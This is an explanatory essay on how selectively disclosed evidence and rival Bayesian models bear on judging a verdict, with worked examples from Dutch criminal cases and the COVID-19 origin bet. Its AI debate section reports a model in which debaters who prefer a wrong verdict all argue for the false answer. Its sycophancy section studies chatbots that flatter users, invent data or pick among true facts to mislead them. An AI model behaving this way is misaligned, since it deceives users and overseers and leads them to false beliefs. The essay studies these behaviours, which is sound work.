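- The employee can hide the log but can't forge it, and showing it costs nothing.
- The judge knows which way the employee wants the verdict to go.
- The judge assumes the worst about silence, and the employee expects this.

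The receipt fails the first requirement because half of all innocent employees don't have one. An employee who has a receipt still gains by showing it, which is the case for d = 1, but an innocent employee without one can't escape suspicion. The employee might also have lost the receipt or not realized that it mattered.

In *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, Bull and Watson (2018) show what can happen when a rational jury misjudges a party's strategy. A defendant accused of robbing a shop at 10 p.m. may have a video of himself in a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. The video's existence is some evidence of innocence, which they call its face-value signal. The decision to show it may also reveal something about what he privately knows. If a guilty defendant would be keener than an innocent one to show the video, seeing it could be evidence of guilt.

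An innocent defendant might therefore withhold the video, fearing that the jury will find it suspicious, while a guilty one shows it, hoping that the jury won't. If the jury believes that only innocent defendants show such videos, it will update its beliefs in the wrong direction. Everyone here is a rational Bayesian with the same prior about the underlying facts, but at least one of them is wrong about what another will do.

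The danger is greatest when the face-value signal is weak. If guilty employees always show their receipts and innocent ones show them with probability d, a receipt shown in court has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/d, which favours innocence unless d is below 0.1. If the ratio at face value were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the receipt would count against the employee whenever d was below 0.5. Bull and Watson conclude that courts concerned about the worst case should exclude evidence when the possible signal from the choice to disclose it outweighs its face value. They offer this as a rationale for the American rule that lets judges keep relevant evidence from a jury when it is too likely to mislead.

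### Naive juries and two opposing sides

A judge may need to be less suspicious of the evidence when the parties compete. Milgrom and John Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), showed that when informed parties have sufficiently opposed interests, even an unsophisticated decision-maker can reach the decision that full information would support. This is because whenever the judge is about to decide wrongly, some party wants to correct the error and has the evidence to do it.

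Froeb and Kobayashi (1996), in *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, reached a similar conclusion for evidence that is costly to produce. The jury in their model starts with biased beliefs and treats selected evidence as a random sample, but it still reaches the full-information decision as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

A simplified version shows how this can happen. Suppose a share p of a large pool of records points to guilt, and the judge wants to estimate p. Each side draws records at random, at a cost of c per record, and shows only the favourable ones. The accuser shows x records and the defence shows y. The judge naively estimates p as x/(x + y). Each side would pay up to S to move the estimate all the way from one end to the other. A favourable record costs the accuser c/p on average and the defence c/(1 − p). Neither side wants to show more or fewer when

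S × y/(x + y)² = c/p and S × x/(x + y)² = c/(1 − p).

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x/y = p/(1 − p), so the judge's estimate is exactly p. The side with more evidence in its favour finds each item more cheaply, so it shows more items.

A judge's bias doesn't have to change the estimate, but this requires both sides to take part. If p is 0.7 and S is 100 times c, the accuser shows 14.7 records on average and the defence 6.3. If the judge is biased as though five records for innocence had already come in, the defence shows five fewer and the estimate stays at 0.7. If the bias is equivalent to ten records, the defence shows nothing, and the accuser stops when the estimate reaches 0.62.

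The simplified version also requires the two sides to have equal resources. If each draw costs the defence twice as much as the accuser, the estimate rises from 0.7 to 0.82. So a critic who wants to excuse a naive jury on these grounds has to know something about the parties' budgets.

### Selection in models of AI debate

In Kovařík and Carey's early model of AI debate, the judge ignores how the evidence was selected. Debate still leads to the true answer if that answer depends on no more facts than each debater can reveal, because either debater can then reveal them all.

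For independent evidence, they also show how an observer can calculate the largest possible error before seeing all the items. If debaters reveal their strongest items first, no later item can be stronger than the last one its side revealed. In the office theft, each side has revealed one item with a strength of 2.30 and two items remain, so the judge's log-odds can be wrong by at most 4.61. The actual error was 3.91. The observer has to know how many items exist, which an outsider to a real dispute seldom does.

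A judge who considers the debaters' motives can sometimes do much better than the one in this model. Kovařík and Carey warn about unfair questions, where one side must establish many facts and the other only has to avoid mentioning them. Suppose the question is whether all five locks in a building were intact, each lock was equally likely to be intact or broken, and each debater can reveal four facts. If all five were intact, the honest debater shows four of them, and the naive judge assigns a probability of 1/2 to all five being intact. But the opponent knows the state of every lock and could have won by revealing a broken one if there were any. A judge who considers this concludes that the fifth lock was intact too. This conclusion depends on the assumption that the opponent would have noticed a broken lock.

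*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) lets the judge deliberately exploit how debaters select evidence. A politician wants to know whether minimum wage increases have gone with higher or lower productivity, and asks two economists with opposing views for four supporting examples each. The politician believes that one side has 32 examples to draw on and the other has 8, but doesn't know which. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from the eight examples alone.

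The politician can learn more by announcing an arbitrary preference in advance, such as for countries whose names have seven letters, because the economist with more examples is more likely to be able to satisfy it. In the full version, the politician considers sets of four examples. One economist can form 35,960 such sets and the other 70. The politician marks a small random fraction of all possible sets for each economist, and tosses a coin in advance for every pair of marked sets to decide who wins. An economist who presents a marked set beats one who doesn't. If the economists know each other's examples, the one with more support can nearly always find a winning set, and the politician picks the right side at least 99.99% of the time.

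If the economists don't know each other's examples, the politician can instead rank all the sets at random and choose whoever presents the higher-ranked one. The side with 8 examples then wins about 0.2% of the time. But all these figures depend on the politician's prior about how many examples each side has. With 22 examples against 18, the weaker side would win 29% of the time under the same ranking rule. Heckett and Conitzer take the prior as given and prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in every large case.

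Anyone who saw only the transcript might find it absurd that this politician decided economic policy by the length of countries' names. The rule makes sense only to someone who knows that the politician announced it beforehand and that the economists chose their examples in response.

Sornwanee (2026), in *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates*, returns to a judge who ignores how evidence was selected, and finds that the number of debaters can determine whether the judge hears the truth. The debaters know which of two answers is right. They commit to answers in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and then present evidence. Each item raises the judge's score for the debater's answer, by slightly more if the answer is true. The debaters mainly want the judge to choose their answer, but they also slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

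All the debaters tell the truth when their number is even and give the wrong answer when it is odd. The judge in effect counts how many debaters support each answer, so the small advantage of true evidence matters only in a tie. With two debaters, one who gives the wrong answer alone will lose. With three there can't be a tie, and if the first two disagree, the last can make either answer win and prefers the false one. The pattern reverses if false answers are slightly easier to support and the debaters slightly prefer the judge to be right. This is a short theoretical paper with a very stylized judge, so it would be rash to choose the number of debaters based on it. It does show that the same flaw in a judge can do no harm in one debate and lead every debater to give the wrong answer in another.

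### An ideal Bayesian and a flattering chatbot

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) studies how a speaker with no view to promote selects evidence. People have come to hold outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots, and many observers blame sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Chandra and colleagues simulate conversations between a chatbot and a user who is unsure whether a claim is true, such as that vaccines are safe. Each round has four steps.

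1. The user voices an opinion, drawn at random from the user's current belief. Someone who is 70% confident that vaccines are safe says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of data. Each points to the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. With probability π it is sycophantic and reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, even if it has to invent the data. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it truthfully.
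4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins.

The user starts out 50% confident of the falsehood, and each conversation lasts 100 rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how often the user ever became at least 99% confident of the falsehood. They chose the parameters arbitrarily, but say the overall pattern doesn't depend strongly on them.

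A naive user assumes the chatbot is impartial. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so 12 more reports for the falsehood than for the truth are enough to make the user more than 99% confident in the falsehood. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often even at π = 0.1, and in half of all conversations at π = 1, where the chatbot always says what the user wants to hear and the first opinion voiced tends to decide the outcome. A chatbot that invented data at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm.

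Chandra and colleagues then restricted the chatbot to choosing which of its two true pieces of data to report. The naive user went wrong less often than when the chatbot could invent data, but still significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, from π = 0.1 upwards. To see why, suppose the chatbot always flatters and the user has just voiced the false opinion. At least one of the two pieces of data will support that opinion with probability 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, so the naive user moves towards the falsehood in 64% of such rounds. If the falsehood were true, the figure would be 84%. A user who knew the chatbot's rule would therefore give a welcome report a likelihood ratio of only 0.84/0.64 = 1.31, and an unwelcome one a ratio of 0.36/0.16 = 2.25 in the other direction. With those ratios, the user moves towards the truth on average.

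An informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but doesn't know how often (π). This user starts with a uniform prior over π and learns about π and the claim together. Informed users went wrong much less often. With a chatbot that could invent data, their error rate was significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, then declined from 0.6 because users noticed such heavy flattery and stopped trusting the chatbot. With the truthful but selective chatbot, the error rate kept rising with π and was significantly above the baseline from 0.2 onwards. The truthful chatbot misled informed users more effectively than the ones that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest this is because selecting among true facts leaves fewer signs.

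The danger to the informed user is limited. When a Bayesian's model is correct, the expected odds given to a falsehood stay constant as evidence comes in. Odds that start at 1 can therefore reach 99 in at most one conversation in 99. This limit applies to the informed user on average, if π varies uniformly as the user's prior assumes. Chandra and colleagues argue that the rate still rises above the baseline, and that small increases matter when very many people use chatbots.

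They compare the informed user's position to Bayesian persuasion, a model introduced by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow in 2011. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a sender and a receiver who share a prior, with the sender publicly committing to a rule for what to reveal in each state of the world. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without evidence, the judge would convict nobody. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. An incriminated defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, so the judge convicts 60% of defendants, half of them innocent. The prosecutor's choice of investigation changes the result even though the judge knows the rule and reasons correctly.

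The chatbot's user is in a weaker position than this judge, because nobody has told the user the rule. The naive and informed users differ only in their priors over π. The naive user is certain that π is 0, while the informed user considers every value equally likely. If a user voices the false opinion ten times and gets ten welcome reports in a row, the probability the user should then assign to that opinion depends on the value of π the user assumes.

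| Value of π the user is certain of | Chatbot may invent data | Chatbot only selects true data |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 0.5 | 0.792 | 0.963 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.938 |

Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate that current chatbots are sycophantic 50% to 70% of the time, which would be a reason to reject the naive user's prior. But a uniform prior doesn't match that estimate either, and the right figure may vary with the chatbot and the topic. A user who says 0.98 after ten welcome reports has made no error by the naive user's model, but a critic who is certain that the chatbot invents its data half the time would call the same user far too confident, with a processing gap of 2.7.

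## What happens when different people model the same case

In the office theft, we could change one part of the model at a time. But anyone modelling a real case must choose the prior, the variables, the arrows and the numbers together, and few cases have had more than one modeller. Three exceptions are a supermarket robbery, a killing near a Dutch village and the origin of COVID-19.

### Two networks from one verdict

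In March 2021 a man with a gun robbed a supermarket in Nieuw-Dordrecht, in the Netherlands. The evidence against the defendant included camera footage, eyewitness statements, the way he walked, a gun and phone location data. No single item was strong, but an appeal court found the combination sufficient and convicted him. In *Investigating the value of qualitative Bayesian networks of complete cases*, Hampson and van Leeuwen each built a network of the case from the court's verdict alone. Both were doctoral students with experience of Bayesian modelling. An outside expert chose and translated the verdict, so that neither knew the case beforehand.

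Each modeller first drew a graph without numbers, then filled in the probability tables, changing the graph where necessary. They compared their work only after finishing both steps.

| | First modeller, graph only | First modeller, with numbers | Second modeller, graph only | Second modeller, with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 23 | 24 | 52 | 52 |
| Arrows | 29 | 25 | 57 | 56 |

The first modeller built the network from idioms, small patterns of nodes that recur in legal cases, and grouped the evidence under motive, opportunity, the gun and the car. The second represented the robbery as a sequence of events, once for an unnamed robber and once for the defendant, and added nodes for whether the two were the same man.

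Some of the difference in size came from software and time rather than disagreement. The first modeller had to leave out evidence because their free software limited the size of the network. The second also spent 9.5 hours on the task, compared with 3.1 for the first.

Both modellers changed their graphs while filling in the numbers. While working on the gun evidence, the first modeller realized that the network needed a separate node for whether the robber's gun was gold. They also deleted an arrow between the two eyewitnesses after trying to fill in the probabilities it required. In the office theft, the equivalent arrow determined whether two identifications multiplied the odds of guilt by 100 or by as little as 10. The second modeller's network still had 52 nodes, but 18 differed from those in the original graph, often because the modeller had made a definition more precise.

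Both modellers said the numbers had prompted these changes and that spending longer on the case would not have. They may be right, but nobody spent the extra hours on a graph without numbers, so the study can't separate the two effects.

The modellers also had trouble keeping the meaning of their variables clear. They repeatedly had to ask each other to explain a node, although they had worked from the same verdict. The second modeller pointed out that someone can fill in part of a probability table with one meaning in mind, forget it, and fill in the rest with another. This mistake can't be detected using probability theory, because the numbers may still be coherent.

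Neither modeller thought the finished network represented all the evidence in the verdict. Neither found a definite fallacy in the court's reasoning, but both found gaps. The first thought the court had been too quick to match the defendant's car and gun with those used in the robbery, and the second noticed that the court had assumed without justification that several sightings were of the same man.

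Hampson and van Leeuwen compare only the structures of their networks. Networks of 24 and 52 nodes could give nearly the same probability of guilt, and two networks with the same graph could give very different probabilities.

### A joint network that neither modeller fully accepted

The two then built a network together and agreed on its numbers. The resulting network, described in van Leeuwen and Hampson's *Casing the Joint*, has 51 nodes and 67 arrows. They set the prior at 0.0001, a rough estimate based on the number of gun-owning men in the area, and added the evidence in approximately the order it emerged.

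| Evidence added | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0001 |
| First witness statements | no more than 0.01 |
| The robber's gait | 0.32 |
| The rest of the prosecution's evidence, except the last item below | 0.94 |
| The defence's evidence | 0.78 |
| A witness's identification of the defendant | 0.998 |

The dependences between items greatly affect this result. Van Leeuwen and Hampson list 17 likelihood ratios, each calculated as though its item were the only evidence. Their product is about 145 billion. But the move from 0.0001 to 0.998 corresponds to a combined ratio of only about 5 million, so treating the items as independent would overstate the evidence by a factor of nearly 30,000.

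The specific features of the car have a likelihood ratio of 12, and a witness's statement about the car has a likelihood ratio of 14. If the two were independent, together they would multiply the odds of guilt by 168. In the network, once the brand is known to match, they only raise the probability of guilt from 0.87 to 0.89, which multiplies the odds by about 1.2. The increase is small because the brand, the features and the statement are all evidence that the robber's car was like the defendant's, and many other people drive a similar car.

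The identification in the last row has the largest ratio, 141. The witness at first said only that she recognized the robber's accent. After hearing who the defendant was, she said the robber was her former partner. Both modellers thought the network gave her identification far too much weight, although they had chosen the probabilities that produced the ratio.

They also rejected the weights of four other items. One witness said the robber had a neck tattoo, which the defendant does not have. If she was right, he is innocent, yet her statement has a ratio of 0.96 and barely helps him. Two other items about the tattoo have a ratio of exactly 1. So does the gun evidence as a whole, although the modellers expected both the similarities between the guns and the conflict over their colour to make some difference.

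Suppose a judge put the probability of guilt at 0.95. Measured against the joint network, the judge has a processing gap of −3.27 and looks much too cautious. If the late identification deserved no weight, the network would give 0.78, and the judge would have a gap of 1.68 in the other direction. The people who built the reference model think the right weight lies somewhere in between, but they haven't said where. A likelihood ratio of 5 or 6 for the identification would bring the network to about 0.95.

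Van Leeuwen and Hampson also calculated the probability of guilt for every possible combination of 16 items, with each item favouring one side or the other. The number of items favouring each side was a poor guide to the result. The probability could be as low as 0.2 with 13 items favouring the prosecution, but either of two particular sets of six items kept it above 0.5 whatever the other ten showed. The modellers thought the second result was wrong too, since guilt would remain more likely than not even if the cars didn't match and an uncontradicted witness had seen a tattoo.

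Whenever the network and their intuition disagreed, they assumed the network was wrong and needed revising. They acknowledge that their intuition might be wrong instead, since people make systematic mistakes with probabilities. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use such a network to check a judge. If modellers adjust the tables until the results look right to them, the network increasingly reflects their own unaided judgement, which may have the same weaknesses as the judge's. But if they adjust nothing, they are left with a network in which the tattoo evidence hardly matters.

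### The killing near Simonshaven

In 2011 a woman died violently while walking with her husband in a recreational area near the Dutch village of Simonshaven. He said that a man had jumped out of the bushes and knocked him unconscious, and that he woke to find her dead. The trial court convicted him. It then emerged that another man had killed three women in the same area. Police found a map in that man's home with crosses near the places where he had killed them. Some of the marked locations had pits where, according to an accomplice, he used to hide. Investigators found nothing to connect that man with the death near Simonshaven, and the appeal court convicted the husband again.

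*Editors' Review and Introduction* (Prakken, Bex and Mackor, 2020) describes six different ways researchers analysed the case from translations of the same court documents. Two of the analyses were Bayesian.

For *Analyzing the Simonshaven Case using Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and colleagues, 2018), four modellers each drafted a network alone, then merged their drafts, in about 24 hours of combined work. The probability of guilt started at a prior of just over 1% and changed as follows. The last column gives approximate factors calculated from the paper's rounded percentages.

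| Evidence added | Probability of guilt afterwards | Approximate effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | |
| Motive and physical capability | 21% | × 25 |
| Associates say he owned that type of gun; a car seen at a pumping station | 53% | × 4 |
| Forensic evidence about the gun | 93% | × 12 |
| A witness contradicts his account of the walk | 96% | × 2 |
| Police handled the scene badly and found nobody in the bushes | 80% | ÷ 6 |
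| Evidence about the other killer | 46% | ÷ 5 |
| The other killer doesn't fit the husband's description | 74% | × 3 |

At 74%, guilt is likely but well short of the 95% that Fenton and his co-authors take as the threshold for conviction. They tested the result by changing each of the network's 99 probabilities in turn. They call the model reasonably robust because only seven of these changes could raise the probability of guilt above 95%, and only two could raise it above 99%.

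That conclusion is too strong. Changing one number at a time misses the effect of changing several at once, and a modeller who is wrong about one number may well be wrong about others. If two changes each multiplied the odds of guilt by 2.6, either alone would raise the probability from 74% to 88%, and together they would raise it to 95%. The search for changes that would convict the husband also provides little information about changes that would help him. For instance, if the forensic evidence had no credibility, the probability of guilt would fall to about 18%.

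The number of other people in the wood also matters a great deal. Fenton and his colleagues report that setting it to 10 raises the probability to just over 95%. They think the opportunity prior, a method they developed later, would probably have led them to assume fewer people than they did. A judge who said 95% would have a processing gap of about 1.9 against the published model and almost none against the same model with ten people in the wood.

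Dahlman (2020), in *De-Biasing Legal Fact-Finders with Bayesian Thinking*, took the simpler approach of multiplying likelihood ratios one after another, without publishing a network. Where items of evidence depended on each other, he either estimated the ratio of one given the other or bundled them under a single ratio. He concluded that the evidence did not prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and that both courts had erred, for example by neglecting dependence and ignoring how probable the evidence would be if the husband were innocent.

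The two Bayesian analyses had different structures, but both led to acquittal, contrary to the courts. Their agreement would be more reassuring if the researchers hadn't discussed drafts of their analyses at shared workshops. The acquittals may also share the weakness of depending on how many other people could have been the killer. Dahlman helped to develop the opportunity prior but didn't use it here, and Prakken and colleagues remark that if he had, his posterior might well have been above his threshold too.

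### Can anyone model a whole case?

Meester, a mathematician, responded to both analyses by rejecting attempts to calculate a probability of guilt for a complete case. His first objection was that the numbers lacked justification. Dahlman estimated that one bundle of evidence was five times more likely if the husband was guilty, but Meester found no argument for choosing 5 rather than 2 or 25. One such choice might not matter much, but the ratios are multiplied together, so if a modeller sets ten of them too high by a factor of 2 each, the combined ratio is too high by a factor of 1,024.

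He also objects that probabilities chosen one by one may contradict each other. For example, if an event has probability 0.8 when some condition holds and 0.5 when it doesn't, its overall probability can't be 0.2, because it has to lie between the other two. He doesn't accuse Dahlman of this error, and he acknowledges that a network prevents it, since its tables always define a single joint distribution.

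He objects that another team would have built a different network. He predicts that any two teams working independently on the same case would reach "vastly different outcomes", and says that a network Dahlman drew but didn't publish was very different from the one by Fenton and colleagues. He argues that their sensitivity analysis doesn't answer this objection because it covers only small changes to one network. That is slightly unfair, since Fenton and colleagues varied each probability over its full range. But they kept the arrows fixed throughout, so his main point stands.

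A more technical problem is how to model the husband's story. The network has one node for whether the husband killed her and another for whether the man in the bushes did, and exactly one of these should be true. Fenton and his colleagues enforced this by adding another node that rules out both being true or both being false. Meester thinks this is incorrect because conditioning on the extra node can change the priors.

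Suppose a modeller gives the husband a prior of 0.01 and the other man 0.99, with no other connection between the two nodes. The probability that only the husband did it is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, and the probability that only the other man did it is 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.9801. Once the extra node rules out the cases where both or neither did it, the husband's probability falls from 0.01 to about 0.0001, before anyone has considered any evidence. Meester reports that the network's builders knew about the problem and thought its effect in this case was small, but says he couldn't check this.

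He also doubts that probability can express every kind of uncertainty. If two people were in a car when it crashed and nothing shows who was driving, a judge may have no reason to believe that either of them was. Probability theory still requires the judge's probabilities for the two to add up to 1. According to Meester, parties had submitted Bayesian reports on complete cases to Dutch courts at least five times by 2019, and the courts dismissed every one. One court worried that using numbers "creates an impression of objectivity".

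Fenton and his colleagues argue that judges have to make these assessments anyway, and that a network replaces hidden subjective judgements with numbers that others can test and challenge. Dahlman values the calculation because it forces him to state his assumptions, and Bozza and colleagues defend subjective priors on the same grounds. These are good reasons to write a model down, but they don't establish that the number it produces is the right standard for somebody else's verdict.

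Fenton and his colleagues also dispute that different modellers must produce different models. Their four separate drafts had reasonably consistent variables and arrows, and differed mainly in how much detail they included. The supermarket robbery seems to suggest the opposite, but its two modellers used different methods, while the four drafters all used the same idioms and had worked together before. A shared method can make people agree about structure, whether or not it is the best method for the case.

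Neil and colleagues' proposal to average rival networks doesn't satisfy Meester either, because it doesn't solve the problem of unfounded numbers and requires another choice of priors. In his court work he uses Bayesian reasoning to clarify the logic of a case, and uses numbers only when they are well founded and relevant. That seems a sensible rule for an expert witness, but a critic who follows it will often have no reference answer to compare with a judge's probability, and will have to look for faults in the judge's reasoning instead.

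### A bet on the origin of COVID-19

The modellers of the two Dutch cases were trying to agree, or at least had no reason to exaggerate, but the third case was a contest with money at stake. Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, applies Bayesian analysis to disputed questions. It concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory, and Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on it. Peter Miller accepted and argued for a natural spillover from animals. After a long debate, both judges, Will Van Treuren and Eric Stansifer, decided in Miller's favour in early 2024.

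Much of the dispute was about how to interpret facts that both sides accepted. Many of the earliest known cases were linked to a market in Wuhan that sold live wild animals, and Wuhan also has a laboratory that studied bat coronaviruses. The market link is strong evidence for a natural origin if a laboratory outbreak would be very unlikely to come to light there, but much weaker evidence if a crowded market is where people would notice an outbreak from any source. The laboratory's location is strong evidence for an accident only if a natural outbreak would have been unlikely to begin in Wuhan. Nobody has a record of comparable pandemics from which to estimate these probabilities.

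In a 2024 review of the debate, the writer Scott Alexander listed six people's odds, including those of both debaters and both judges. They spanned more than twenty orders of magnitude. Miller's odds were the most extreme, and he has said he didn't mean them seriously, so the full range is a poor measure of how far people really disagreed.

Wilf complained about the effect of averaging extreme numbers. Suppose one debater claims odds of 10 to 1 for a hypothesis and the other claims 100 to 1 against it. A judge who averages their log-odds arrives at about 3 to 1 against. If the second debater claims a million to 1 instead, the same judge arrives at about 316 to 1 against, although nobody has produced new evidence. Averaging the two probabilities would remove most of the incentive to exaggerate, since the judge would move only from 0.46 to 0.45. But a debater with a good reason for an extreme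 number could then hardly make use of it.

The argument over method continued after the debate. The economist Andrew Levin published a Bayesian assessment of the origin as a working paper in 2025, and the statistician Andrew Gelman has expressed doubts about such comparisons because each hypothesis covers several scenarios. A laboratory accident might involve a virus that researchers had modified or one they had only collected, and a natural spillover might have happened at the market or somewhere else. As with the evening theft, which hypothesis a piece of evidence supports can depend on the weights given to these scenarios.

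### How much the three cases can show about the spread

These cases are too few and too unusual to show how much modellers typically disagree. The two people who modelled the robbery published one joint answer. The two Bayesian analyses of Simonshaven came from people who knew each other's work. The COVID-19 estimates came from people who had followed the same debate, including two with a financial stake in its outcome. Researchers also choose cases like these because they are difficult, and modellers would presumably agree more often about easier ones, such as a theft filmed by three cameras.

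No one has an independently verified answer against which to grade the networks. The courts convicted both Dutch defendants, but grading the networks by those convictions would assume that the courts were right, which the networks were supposed to help check. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. A wide spread of answers shows that most must be far from any single correct answer, but it doesn't show which ones. A narrow spread could mean that everyone made the same mistake.

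The spread within a single model is easier to interpret, because the same people supplied both answers. The Simonshaven network could give 74% or 95%, depending on how many people its builders assumed were in the wood, and the robbery network could give 0.78 or 0.998, depending on how far its builders trusted one witness. A critic relying on only one of these figures could accuse a judge of an error that the model's own builders might not consider one.

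## Using a range of models instead of one

A critic who can't show that one reference model is right can use several. The critic works out the answer under every admissible model and faults a judge only if the judge's answer lies outside the range of those answers. Statisticians, philosophers and forensic scientists have developed versions of this idea, and they disagree about whether it works.

### Checking an answer against a range

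The procedure has five steps.

1. Before looking at the judge's answer, list the parts of the model that reasonable people dispute and the values that each part could reasonably take.
2. Drop combinations that make no sense together. A prior that counts only key holders, for example, doesn't belong with a story in which the drawer was open.
3. Calculate the posterior under each remaining combination, using only the evidence the judge saw.
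4. Note the lowest and highest answers.
5. Fault the judge only if its answer lies outside them, and measure the fault from the nearer end.

Suppose the critics in the office theft accept any prior from 1/100 to 1/10. They disagree about whether the second witness repeated the first, so the second identification could have a likelihood ratio anywhere from 1 to 10. They agree about everything else. Raising either number raises the probability of guilt, so the probability is lowest when both are at their minimum and highest when both are at their maximum.

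| Prior | Ratio for the second witness | Probability of guilt | Processing gap of a judge who says 0.95 | Processing gap of a judge who says 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 1 | 0.048 | 5.93 | 3.39 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 0.336 | 3.63 | 1.09 |
| 1/10 | 1 | 0.357 | 3.53 | 0.99 |
| 1/10 | 10 | 0.847 | 1.23 | −1.31 |

The models give probabilities from 0.048 to 0.847. A judge who answers 0.95 is overconfident by at least 1.23 in log-odds, whichever of these models is right. A judge who answers 0.60 would be overconfident under some of the models and too cautious under others, so a critic can't show an error in either direction while the choice of model is disputed. That doesn't mean the judge reasoned well, since someone who picked 0.60 at random would pass too.

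The critic should calculate the selection gap separately within each model, because comparing two ranges can hide it. Leaving out the alibi receipt produces a selection gap of 2.30 in every model in this set, so that charge holds whichever of them is used. Yet the range without the receipt, 0.336 to 0.982, overlaps heavily with the range on all the evidence, 0.048 to 0.847, which could make the receipt seem unimportant.

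### Ways of building the set

In the 1980s the statistician James Berger and others developed robust Bayesian analysis, which measures how far an answer depends on a prior that nobody can specify exactly. One of its standard tools is the contamination class. It starts from a base prior π₀ and a number ε between 0 and 1, and admits every prior of the form

π = (1 − ε)π₀ + εq,

where q can be any distribution at all. The number ε is the share of the prior that the analyst is willing to doubt.

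Let P₀ be the posterior probability of guilt under the base prior, and m₀ the probability of the evidence under it. Let L(G) be the highest probability that any story of guilt gives the evidence, and L(I) the highest that any story of innocence gives it. The posterior then runs

from (1 − ε)m₀P₀ / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL(I)]

to [(1 − ε)m₀P₀ + εL(G)] / [(1 − ε)m₀ + εL(G)].

The lower answer comes from putting all the doubtful share on the innocent story that best explains the evidence, and the upper answer comes from putting it on the guilty story that best explains it. With a base prior of 1/100, a combined likelihood ratio of 50 and ε = 0.1, the probability of guilt in the office theft ranges from 0.31 to 0.86. The class is lopsided because the prior for guilt can rise from 0.01 to 0.109 but can fall only to 0.009, so it mostly accommodates judges who are more suspicious than the base prior. Because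 the class also allows absurd choices of q, Berger studied narrower classes in which q must have a sensible shape, such as a single peak.

In *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991), Peter Walley uses a set of distributions to represent what one person believes, without assuming that one of them is right. Robust analysis usually does assume that there is one right prior, which the analyst can't pin down. In Walley's approach, your lower probability for guilt is the most you would pay for a ticket that is worth 1 if the employee is guilty, and your upper probability is the least you would sell it for. For an ordinary Bayesian the two prices are equal. For someone with no evidence either way, such as a judge asked who was driving in Meester's example of the crashed car, they could be 0 and 1.

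A credal network is a Bayesian network whose tables contain sets of probabilities instead of single numbers. It can handle the dispute about the witnesses if the analyst keeps the arrow between them and lets the chance of repetition range from 0 to 1. Many other disputes about arrows each require a separate network. The bounds on the posterior can also be hard to compute. If each probability varies separately within its range, the extreme posteriors come from probabilities at the ends of their ranges. A network like the one for Simonshaven, with 99 adjustable probabilities, has 2⁹⁹ such combinations, or about 6 × 10²⁹. Cassio de Campos and Fabio Cozman proved in 2005 that finding exact bounds can be NP-hard even in networks simple enough that ordinary Bayesian calculation is easy.

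Varying a single number is much easier. The probability of guilt together with the evidence, and the probability of the evidence, are both straight-line functions of any one entry x in a table, so the posterior always has the form

f(x) = (ax + b) / (cx + d).

Let x be the probability that an innocent employee has a receipt. With a prior of 1/100 and independent witnesses, the probability of guilt is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.99x), which gives 0.336 at x = 0.5. The critic can also solve for the x that would make 0.95 the right answer. It is about 0.013, which would make receipts rarer among innocent employees than among guilty ones. The critic learns from this what the judge would have had to believe about the receipt, but the calculation holds everything else fixed, which was the weakness of the robustness test for the Simonshaven network.

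### Ranges that are too wide

Meester's worry about small errors multiplying applies to ranges too. If the best estimate of the probability of guilt is 0.5, and each of ten likelihood ratios could be too high or too low by a factor of 2, the range runs from 0.001 to 0.999, and hardly any judge's probability would fall outside it.

The extremes require all ten errors to go the same way. If the errors were independent and each equally likely to go either way, the right answer would lie between 0.2 and 0.8 about two-thirds of the time. But to say this, the critic must assume a probability distribution over the errors, which the range was supposed to make unnecessary.

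Evidence can also widen a range, an effect called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman studied it in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities* (1993). Suppose a colleague knows whether the employee is guilty and tosses a fair coin to decide whether to tell the truth or lie. Before he speaks, everyone agrees that the probability he will tell the truth is exactly 0.5. If he then says "guilty", he is telling the truth only if the employee is guilty, so the probability that he is telling the truth now runs from 0.048 to 0.847. If he says "innocent", it runs from 0.153 to 0.952. Either answer turns complete agreement into wide disagreement, and everyone can predict this before he speaks.

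Roger White used a similar coin example in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) to argue that rational people don't have imprecise beliefs. It seems wrong to abandon 0.5 on hearing a statement that you know carries no information about guilt. A defender of imprecise beliefs can reply that nothing odd happens within any one model. Once the colleague has spoken, asking whether he told the truth amounts to asking whether the employee is guilty, which the critics already disagreed about. This reply helps explain dilation, but dilation still makes it harder to check a judge. Before the colleague spoke, a critic could fault any answer except 0.5, but afterwards both 0.2 and 0.8 are acceptable.

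### Nearly identical models with opposite answers

Using a range of models can fail completely if the critic admits every model that is very close to some trusted one. Houman Owhadi, Clint Scovel and Tim Sullivan proved in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference* (2015) that, under their assumptions, two people with arbitrarily similar models can reach opposite conclusions from the same data, and a slight change to a given model can produce almost any desired answer.

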